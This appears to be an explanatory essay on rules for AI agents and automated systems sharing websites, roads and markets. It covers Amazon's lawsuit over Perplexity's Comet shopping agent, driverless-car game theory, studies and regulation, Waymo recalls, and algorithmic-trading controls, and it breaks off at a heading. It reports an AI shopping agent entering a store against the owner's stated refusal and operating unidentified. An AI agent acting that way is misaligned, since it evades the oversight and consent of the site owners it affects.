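Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can browse and buy things for the user. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon had asked Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store about a year before the lawsuit. Perplexity agreed, but let its agents into the store again when it released Comet. Amazon tried to block the Assistant and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, but neither worked. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that Perplexity had declined to add a note to Comet's User-Agent header showing when the Assistant was active. The note would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

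Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

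On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that permission from Amazon's customers could not make up for that. Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

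### Who "accesses" the store

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Its decision depended on how Comet works, which it took largely from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and others. When a user asks the Assistant to find running shoes on Amazon, this is roughly what happens:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
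2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers work out the next step and send instructions back to the user's computer.
4. The Assistant follows the instructions in the browser, for example by clicking a button, and the browser sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. The judges relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision under which "access" means entering a computer system or part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this, and the judges read "whoever" as a person or company. The Assistant, however advanced, is a tool and can't be the one who enters.

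That alone doesn't clear Perplexity, because a company can break into a system with a tool. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant inside customers' password-protected accounts. But the court held that the user enters Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity doesn't enter it by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

On the court's view, Perplexity is much like a friend who guides a shopper over the phone without entering the shop. The comparison is imperfect because the shopper still walks around and picks things up, while a Comet user may not even be watching. At the June hearing, according to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung had suggested a comparison less favourable to Perplexity, in which the user gives the company a key and the company goes in. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to a browser that fills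 in a customer's address at the checkout. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court didn't choose between the two sides' comparisons.

The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts read truly ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that if Perplexity's access was illegal, its users could be committing a crime by helping. They rejected the California claim for the same reason as the federal one, although California defines access more broadly.

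Amazon's evidence of harm was weak too. The company argued that the Assistant might not find the best product or price, but SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the court thought customers would blame the Assistant, because they had chosen to use it. The court also found little evidence of a security risk.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider on 18 August, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit continues in the lower court, because the appeal settled only whether the temporary ban should stand.

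### Agents on a company's own servers

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Cooley's lawyers think the result could change if a developer controlled the agent more closely or contacted the website directly from its own servers.

Meta's assistant Muse, released in September 2026, may be an example. It runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Its requests to a shop's website presumably come from a computer that Meta controls, so Meta would find it harder to argue that only the user has visited the site.

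A court would then have to decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the website's owner has refused access, a question the Ninth Circuit avoided. Judge Chesney thought permission wasn't enough. The Ninth Circuit also held the company Power Ventures liable in 2016 for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. But developers have a good defence for pages that anyone can read without logging in, because the Ninth Circuit held in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ that copying public data isn't access "without authorization". The legal risk for agents hosted by a company is therefore probably greatest inside customers' accounts.

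Meta could still argue that its users are the ones accessing the website. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, compares the ruling to a copyright case about Cablevision's remote video recorders. The court in that case held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button, even though the company provided the recorder as a service. But a recorder has very little left to decide once someone presses "record", whereas an agent asked for running shoes chooses the shop, the pair and every click.

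*Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's article in WSGR Data Advisor, advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents use. If developers follow this advice, more agents will run in users' browsers, where they are hardest for websites to recognise. The Ninth Circuit's ruling could make agents harder to identify, though it didn't decide whether they should identify themselves.

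### Why sites want the right to refuse

Amazon argues that shopping agents, like food delivery apps, should be open about what they are and respect a business's decision not to take part. It made this argument after it began blocking Muse on 20 September (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On this view, a shop shouldn't have to prove that a particular agent is harmful to turn it away, just as a restaurant doesn't have to prove that a delivery app is.

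Security is a more specific reason to turn agents away. An agent logged in to a customer's account can spend money and may be able to see past orders and home addresses. If it doesn't identify itself, the shop may struggle to tell it from a thief with a stolen password. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords and that they go into secure storage. Both could be true, because Meta could store a password that the AI model never sees. A customer might reasonably worry about either Meta storing the password or the model seeing it.

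Users have privacy complaints too. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports that Perplexity faced a class action in November 2026 over whether the setting for Comet's access to browsing history works. A shop might therefore not want to rely on an agent developer's assurances, although the lawsuit doesn't show that Comet is unsafe for shops.

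Amazon also has advertising income at stake, because agents don't look at ads. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10% of its revenue. The company says agents skip the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Scot Wingo, who advises shops on AI agents, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon doesn't want to be just "the back end of the internet". If an agent chooses the product, the customer may hardly notice which shop it came from.

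Lost advertising is a legitimate concern because ads help pay for the store, but it is a better argument for charging agents than for banning them. A fee could replace the lost income, but it would do nothing about a stolen password.

### Why users want their own tools

Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user. A customer who is allowed to compare prices and place an order should be able to have software do both, much as someone with poor eyesight can use a program that reads the page aloud. The shop still gets the sale, and the customer doesn't have to look at sponsored products.

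Civil-liberties groups are more worried about how the CFAA, an anti-hacking law, could be used than about shopping. The EFF says that large companies often use it to bully smaller ones that make useful tools, and that even developers who only help people use websites in new ways ask the EFF about their legal risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a joint brief on behalf of research and journalism. Journalists and researchers study online platforms with browser extensions and other tools, often through accounts that volunteers let them access. If a platform's refusal were enough to make this illegal, the platform could use the CFAA to stop people investigating it.

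Amazon is also a competitor. In May 2026 it announced that its own AI shopping assistant would answer queries in the store's search bar. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). A shop that can exclude every outside agent can make its own the only one available, and that agent has less reason to mention that a product is cheaper elsewhere.

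These are good reasons to let people use agents, but they don't explain why an agent should hide that it is one. The practical reason is that Amazon would block it. If agents must identify themselves, sites can exclude them unless the law also limits the grounds for refusal. The law might let a shop turn away an agent that mishandles passwords but not one that merely ignores ads. Courts would then have to judge whether a shop's security concerns were genuine, which Amazon would presumably dislike.

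### What a site can still do

The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon tells Muse's users that the agent's access breaks conditions "to which our customers have agreed". On 21 September, it also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, relying on contract law and accusing the company of misleading the Ninth Circuit. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet works, because the August ruling depended on those facts.

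Contract claims can succeed where anti-hacking claims fail. After hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit, a lower court found that the company had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent ban on the conduct that broke the agreement.

Amazon's clearest agreement, though, is with its customers. It could close the accounts of people who use Comet, but it would be turning away people who came to buy something. To sue Perplexity, it might argue that the company interfered with its customer contracts or its servers. The Ninth Circuit left such claims open. Goldman sees a danger in relying on terms of service, because if people had to check every site's rules first, ordinary browsing could get them into legal trouble. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a site that has stated its wishes as clearly as Amazon did.

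A site can also block agents without going to court, since the ruling gives them no right to enter. The mildest method is robots.txt, a file in which a site asks particular bots to stay away. Amazon used it in November 2025 against the bot that fetches live pages for ChatGPT users, but EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the request isn't legally binding and bots can ignore it. Blocking traffic works better against agents hosted by a company, which may use a recognisable set of addresses, than against agents in a customer's browser, which use the customer's address. A shop that tries to block browser agents will probably turn away some people too.

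Fees and separate interfaces offer a compromise. A shop could give agents an interface that lists prices and takes orders but doesn't reveal the customer's past purchases, and charge a small commission on each sale. This would meet some of the security concerns and replace some of the advertising income. The shop couldn't charge much, however, because agents could avoid a high fee by going back to the ordinary pages in the customer's browser. Fees will therefore work better where the shop can detect agents that try to avoid them, or where the interface is so much faster and more reliable that operators will pay to use it.

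Businesses were still treating agents differently in October 2026. *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* (Manic, 2026) describes how three of them responded that month to the same problem, which is that agents do things for customers that the customers wouldn't do themselves. For instance, an agent could check the price of a flight every minute, when a person might check it twice a day.

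Amazon can refuse agents and still keep many of its customers, because they will come to its store anyway. A small shoe shop has much less freedom to refuse them, since an agent that can't get in will buy from one of the many other shops it visits.

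## Driving rules for roads shared with driverless cars

People on a public street can't choose which cars they meet, whereas a website can try to keep AI agents out. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. It develops the software and owns the cars, so there is little doubt about which company controls them. Other people on the road mostly need to know whether a driverless car will give way.

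### Right of way as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses, but the worst result for both is that neither swerves. Pedestrians and drivers play a milder version at any crossing without traffic lights, regardless of who legally has priority.

Suppose a pedestrian gains B by crossing first and loses C if the car hits them, and the chance that the car yields is q. Stepping out is worth qB − (1 − q)C on average, while waiting is worth nothing, so stepping out is better when q is greater than C/(B + C). C is much larger than B because a broken leg matters far more than a few seconds saved. If C is 10,000 times B, stepping out is better only if fewer than about one car in 10,000 would fail to stop. Nearly all drivers stop for someone in the road, but a few are drunk or looking at their phones, and that risk is enough to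 make most people wait.

Millard-Ball (2018) applied game theory to driverless cars in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. If a car always yields, pedestrians can take priority whenever they like. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball expected this to slow the cars down in cities and perhaps put people off using them, but thought it might also encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking.

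The argument holds only if people recognise a driverless car, and The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that Millard-Ball stated this assumption explicitly. The car must also have room to stop. However cautious its software, q is close to zero for someone who steps out three metres in front of a car at full speed.

### How drivers and pedestrians treat driverless cars

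People exploit cooperative machines in laboratory games, but doing so on a road could get them hurt. The best recent evidence from roads is *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026), which used Waymo cars' recordings of surrounding traffic. It compared 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of the Waymo with 3,172 in which a driver cut in front of a nearby human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. The difference remained in cases with similar speeds (7.51 vs. 9.25 metres).

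Alhuraish and colleagues think some drivers may be taking advantage of driverless cars' tendency to yield. They also suggest a more innocent explanation, that drivers have learned that the cars brake reliably and feel safe leaving less room. Earlier studies they cite found that people also follow driverless cars more closely. The innocent explanation fits that finding better, because a driver following a car gains nothing from its tendency to yield.

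The shorter gaps are also less dangerous than they sound. The car cutting in was usually faster than the Waymo, so the gap was growing. The Waymo was catching up in only 61 of the 706 cases. Gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous kind, were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% vs. 14.4%). The dataset dates from 2021, and some of the difference may be due to how Waymo's cars drive, including the larger gaps they leave ahead.

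Pedestrians don't clearly behave as Millard-Ball predicted. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) examined encounters in which either the pedestrian or the vehicle gave way to avoid a crash. The pedestrian gave way in 46% of encounters with automated vehicles and 37% of those with human-driven ones. The paper suggests that people are warier of automated vehicles because the vehicles are unfamiliar, in which case the caution may wear off.

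Some people test the limits once they know that a car will stop. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) asked 27 people to cross 20 times each in front of a real self-driving vehicle. It moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and a person on board could stop it at any moment. The vehicle chose at random between full and half speed. It became more likely to slow down as it and the pedestrian got closer, but it was never certain to do so. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. The person on board made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved all said they had deliberately tested that person and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard.

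Soni and Fox estimated from the pedestrians' choices that a collision mattered no more to them than losing three seconds. Someone with that preference who saves one second by going first should step out whenever q is above 3/4. People would not accept those odds in front of a normal car, so the estimate mostly reflects how harmless the vehicle was. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much risk people will take in traffic than of their tendency to yield more as a conflict gets closer.

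### Making the cars more assertive

A driverless car that stops for everyone may never get through a busy street. Soni and Fox propose giving the car a small chance of not yielding. If pedestrians care enough about avoiding a collision, even a tiny chance will make them wait. But a developer would then be choosing to put people at risk to save passengers time, which would be hard to defend after an injury. Soni and Fox suggest that the car could come uncomfortably close to people instead of threatening to hit them. A car that creeps forward shows that it intends to go, and it can still stop.

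The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo had made its cars more assertive because their excessive caution was disrupting traffic. Passengers and the drivers behind may welcome this, but other road users have to relearn what the cars will do. A pedestrian used to cars that always stop may step out in front of one that now stops less readily.

### Driver assistance and taking turns

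Automation can also change how human drivers treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robot cars over the internet. Two players started at opposite ends of a single road, and each earned more the sooner they reached the other end. A car that left the road to let the other pass lost 75% of its speed. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

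Some cars braked automatically before a collision, which gave the players time to decide who should go first. Others steered off the road automatically at the last moment, which removed the danger of a head-on crash and with it the main reason to give way. Suppose a clear run is worth 10 points, giving way costs 3 and an automatic swerve costs 2. Your points are then:

| | The other driver goes straight | The other driver gives way |
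|---|---|---|
| You go straight, without automatic steering | 0 (crash) | 10 |
| You go straight, with automatic steering | 8 | 10 |
| You give way | 7 | 7 |

You should give way if you expect the other driver to go straight, unless there is automatic steering, which makes going straight better whatever the other driver does.

Half the pairs could also send each other the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which players took turns.

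| Type of assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Each group had only 15 pairs, so the small differences among pairs without messages mean little. The contrast among pairs with messages is much more convincing. Drivers with automatic steering rarely used the messages and often sped past each other before they could read one.

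When players could send messages, those with automatic steering earned 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for those driving manually, and they crashed less. But the norm of taking turns disappeared, and drivers may need it where no machine will steer for them. Incentives can't fully explain this loss. With both kinds of assistance, going straight cost more than giving way, so pairs could have earned the most by taking turns, but they seldom did.

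Shirado and colleagues also switched off automatic steering halfway through the game for 15 other pairs, who then gave way no more often than before. The researchers conclude that the effect lasts after the assistance ends. But these pairs had automatic steering from the start, so they had no established habit of taking turns for it to disrupt. A stronger test would let pairs form that habit first, then turn automatic steering on and later off. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 120 pairs, again found that automatic steering made drivers more self-interested, in both physical and virtual cars.

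### A formula for keeping a safe distance

A driving instructor can tell a learner to keep a safe distance, but software needs a number. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2m)

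If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The letters stand for:

- v, the speed of the car behind
- u, the speed of the car in front
- t, the time the car behind takes to respond
- a, the most it might accelerate before responding
- b, the weakest braking it will then apply
- m, the hardest the car in front might brake

The formula describes a bad case in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes fairly gently. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it responds, and the third is the distance it then takes to stop. The last term is the stopping distance of the car in front, which gives the car behind some extra room.

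Two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The car behind takes one second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. The car in front might brake at 8 m/s². The car behind could travel 21 metres before braking and 60.5 metres while braking, and the car in front could stop in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The common advice to stay two seconds behind gives 40 metres at this speed.

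The result depends heavily on the braking rate assumed for the car behind. The next table varies only that rate. The last column shows how many 5-metre cars could use one lane in an hour if they all kept that gap.

| Weakest braking by the car behind | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | 880 |
| 4 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,740 |
| 8 m/s² | 26.3 m | 2,300 |

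A developer can make a car drive less cautiously without changing its sensors or steering, by assuming that it will brake harder in an emergency. Emergency stops are then less comfortable for passengers, and the car can crash if the road is too wet for it to brake as hard as assumed. IEEE 2846, a technical standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a driverless car's safety model has to make but doesn't set their values, so somebody still has to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

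Under the formula, with the settings from the example, a driverless car at 45 km/h must stay about 27 metres behind a car doing 52 km/h. A driver who cuts in 7.58 metres ahead leaves far too small a gap. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assigns the blame to that driver, but the driverless car still has to drop back, which makes room for another driver to cut in.

### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

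Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard for how safe self-driving vehicles should be and leaves others to set numerical thresholds. The government must write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That standard is higher than the average driver's, which is lowered by people who are tired, drunk or distracted. British courts already apply a similar test in careless driving cases, where the offence is driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver.

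The standard doesn't require maximum caution. Examiners in British driving tests mark learners down for hesitating too much, and a competent driver doesn't wait at every junction until the road is empty. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid extreme caution, but the standard doesn't specify whether they should assume braking of 4 or 6 m/s².

Most of this had not yet taken effect in December 2026. The government planned to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

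### California's notices for cars with no driver

Police in California used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car ran a red light. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told the Miami Herald that new rules were meant "to address the gap". Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car commit a moving violation can send its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

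The DMV investigates the notice and decides what the company has to fix. The Washington Times (2026) reports that if the company can't fix it, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. Unlike a traffic ticket, the notice carries no fine, according to Wheelfront, and the DMV's announcement of the rules doesn't mention one.

Losing permission to operate may work better than a fine, because it takes away income and the company can regain permission by changing the software. According to San Francisco figures reported by Herger (2026) in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by 17 July 2026, and paid $957,008 in all. The rate nearly doubled, though that may only mean that Waymo had more cars on the road. The fines averaged about $115 a ticket, which a driver would notice but a large company can treat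 as a cost of doing business.

Some of California's new rules would make no sense for human drivers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless cars, for example around a fire. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. No city could reach every human driver that quickly, so this separate rule takes advantage of something machines do better. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. These emergency provisions have also applied since 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

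### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to stop or slow down for such buses and then drive past while children might still be crossing. Waymo gave the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

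Waymo programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no trouble with school buses until an August update changed how the software predicted what others would do. Some cars then wrongly classified themselves as blocking a school bus and drove on to get out of its way, so the rule against obstructing buses overrode the much more important rule to stop for school buses. All 3,067 cars had the same fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

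Waymo finished updating every car on 17 November and filed the recall in December, but the violations continued. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, one of its cars stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. A software fix for the original fault would not have prevented this error.

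The Waymo had been the first to stop, and five other vehicles also passed that bus, so human drivers clearly break the rule too. Still, the Waymo merits a more thorough investigation because a fault in its software or in the instructions to remote staff can affect the whole fleet.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total is withheld from the public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Waymo's statement and NHTSA's finding can both be true if most of the later violations happened during the winter. Without the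 total or the number of buses the cars met, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's cars illegally pass school buses more often than people do.

### The freeway ban

California acted faster over construction zones. NHTSA had already published a recall because Waymo's software could let cars enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, and Waymo limited freeway driving while it worked on a fix. Then three of its cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that another Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280.

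The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt near the construction site and no cars collided.

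A licensing authority can ban a whole fleet of driverless cars from freeways because three of them ignored traffic cones, though it could hardly ban a million human drivers for the same reason. The restriction covers only the roads where the cars have gone wrong, so Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets. The drawback is that the ban also applies to cars that would have driven well on the freeway.

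### Lamps that mark a self-driving car

Waymo's taxis are easy to recognise by their roof sensors, but a private car that sometimes drives itself looks like any other, and the person in the driver's seat may or may not be driving. Turquoise marker lamps can show when the car is driving itself. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California would allow the lamps on its test cars for two years and Nevada would allow them on cars sold from the 2026 model year. Neither state made the lamps compulsory.

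If a car has lamps that show when it is driving itself, a police officer can see whether a driver who is watching a film is breaking the law. The lamps may also help other drivers recognize self-driving cars and take advantage of them. Volvo said in 2016 that it would leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked because it expected people to challenge them.

There is little evidence on whether a label alone has this effect. The Waymo recordings can't separate the effect of how the cars look from the effect of how they drive. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues tested the label more directly in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2018), where a person secretly drove a car that sometimes carried "self-driving" signs. The 24 participants showed no clear difference in how close they would let the car come before deciding not to cross. With so few people, the study could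 easily have missed a modest effect. By contrast, Alhuraish and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment by S. Soni, Reddy and colleagues in which drivers accepted smaller gaps around an automated vehicle.

A convincing test would have the same hidden drivers follow the same routes for months, with the lamp on for half the trips. Until someone runs one, the main reasons for lamps are that they are useful to the police and that people want to know whether a car is driving itself.

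### Lanes of their own

A lane reserved for driverless cars would keep other drivers from cutting in. China designed the Beijing–Xiong'an expressway with lanes set aside for automated driving. Cars in such a lane could also follow each other more closely. Under the safe-distance formula, the safe gap at 20 metres per second falls from 56.5 metres to about 2.5 if every car brakes equally hard, at 8 m/s², and responds within a tenth of a second because the cars signal to each other by radio.

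That calculation fails if even one car has worn brakes or a person drives into the lane by mistake. While there are few driverless cars, a reserved lane would also be nearly empty even when the lanes next to it are jammed. And a reserved lane doesn't help at street crossings, where pedestrians and cars have to share the road.

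## Trading and pricing rules for markets shared with algorithms

People and algorithms trade in the same market on stock exchanges, usually without knowing whether the other side is a person or an algorithm. Regulators put extra duties on the firms that run the algorithms. Shops and landlords also let software set their prices, but legislators have only recently begun to write rules for that.

### Tests, limits and kill switches

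The EU's main rules on algorithmic trading are MiFID II, a directive on investment firms and exchanges, and RTS 6, a set of technical standards in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). They define the term broadly. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, trading is algorithmic if a computer decides any feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size, even if a person approves every order. Trading isn't algorithmic if software only points out an opportunity and a person then decides on the order and enters it.

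Firms that trade this way have four main duties that don't apply to someone who types in orders by hand.

| Duty | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test each algorithm before using it and after any change that could alter its behaviour, and check that its systems could handle twice the busiest trading of the past six months |
| Limits before a trade | Block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and cap how many messages it sends and how often a strategy repeats itself |
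| Kill switch | Be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once |
| Flag | Mark each order that an algorithm generated, and identify the algorithm and whoever initiated the order |

Unlike the labels that reduce cooperation in experiments, the flag is invisible to other traders. The exchange keeps it and gives it to regulators on request. The flag lets investigators trace a harmful order to one algorithm without giving other traders a reason to treat that algorithm worse.

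ESMA says the limits must include hard blocks, which a trader can't override or avoid by splitting a large order into small ones. It also recommends soft blocks, which are warnings at a lower threshold that the trader can dismiss. RTS 6 doesn't cover firms with only human traders, but ESMA expects them to guard against mistaken orders too and encourages them to adopt the same limits where appropriate.

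The US market access rule applies to orders from both people and algorithms because it depends on how an order reaches the exchange. The final rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), requires a broker with access to an exchange to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. With few exceptions, the broker must run these controls itself rather than leave them to its customers.

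### The failures behind the rules

In January 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule, citing faster, more automated trading and brokers' practice of letting customers send orders straight to exchanges. On 6 May 2010, one large automated sell order set off the Flash Crash, in which US share indices briefly fell by about 6%. The SEC adopted the rule that November.

The SEC's market access rule did not prevent a costly failure at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. On 1 August 2012, a software fault made Knight place millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The firm lost $460 million. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that automatic emails could have revealed the problem before the market opened, but nobody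 reviewed them in time. Knight's risk monitor also couldn't stop the orders because it wasn't connected to the system that sent them. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The trading loss was 38 times as large and probably did more to make other firms careful.

A limit is also useless if the firm sets it too high. Mondaq's *SEC settles charges with firm for market access rule violations* describes a firm that disrupted the market at least fifteen times between late 2012 and mid-2014. The firm had set limits, but at levels "so high that it rendered them ineffective". Regulators let each firm choose its own limits, much as developers choose the braking rates in the safe-distance formula for driverless cars.

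ESMA's guidance on limits followed a 2022 crash in Nordic share prices that began with a human error. Britain's financial regulator later found that a Citigroup trader in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but had created an order for $444 billion. The bank's system blocked part of the order, the trader dismissed a pop-up warning about the rest, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled it. A hard block on the whole order would have prevented this. The case is a good reason to limit human orders too, since a typing error does far more damage once an algorithm acts on it.

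### Races measured in microseconds

Order limits don't address differences in speed. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive, so a trader who is a millionth of a second ahead gets the trade.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this design for a costly race for speed. The main losers are market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices and earn the difference. Suppose a market maker offers to sell at $10.00, and news then raises the share's value to $10.05. The market maker rushes to cancel the offer while nine other fast firms rush to buy. If all ten are equally fast, the market maker has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling in time. Market makers recover these losses by widening the gap between their two prices, so people who never join the race pay more to trade.

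Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then processes them together at a single price. If one firm is a microsecond faster than its rivals, its lead matters only when news arrives in the last microsecond, which is 1/100,000 of the interval. Buyers also have to compete on price. If several firms want the shares on offer at $10.00, they bid the price up towards $10.05, so the market maker loses little.

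In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that batching should make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting to absorb a sudden sale.

A person trading by hand would hardly notice a delay of a tenth of a second. The delay matters more to a firm that trades related shares in several places, because the firm won't know at once whether an order has gone through. An exchange that switched alone would have to compete with others that offer an immediate price. Exchanges also earn money from selling fast connections, so they have little reason to go first. Taiwan's stock exchange did the opposite in 2020, replacing auctions held every few seconds with continuous trading.

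Some exchanges have instead tried speed bumps, which delay incoming orders slightly. IEX, a US exchange, delays them by 350 microseconds. This gives the exchange time to update the prices of certain orders automatically, but it doesn't help a market maker withdraw an ordinary offer, because the cancellation is delayed too. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay that market makers could largely avoid. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that this helped fast market makers on Alpha but raised trading costs across the Canadian market. Neither exchange ran batch auctions, so these results mainly show that delaying only some traders can raise costs for others.

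### People trading alongside machines

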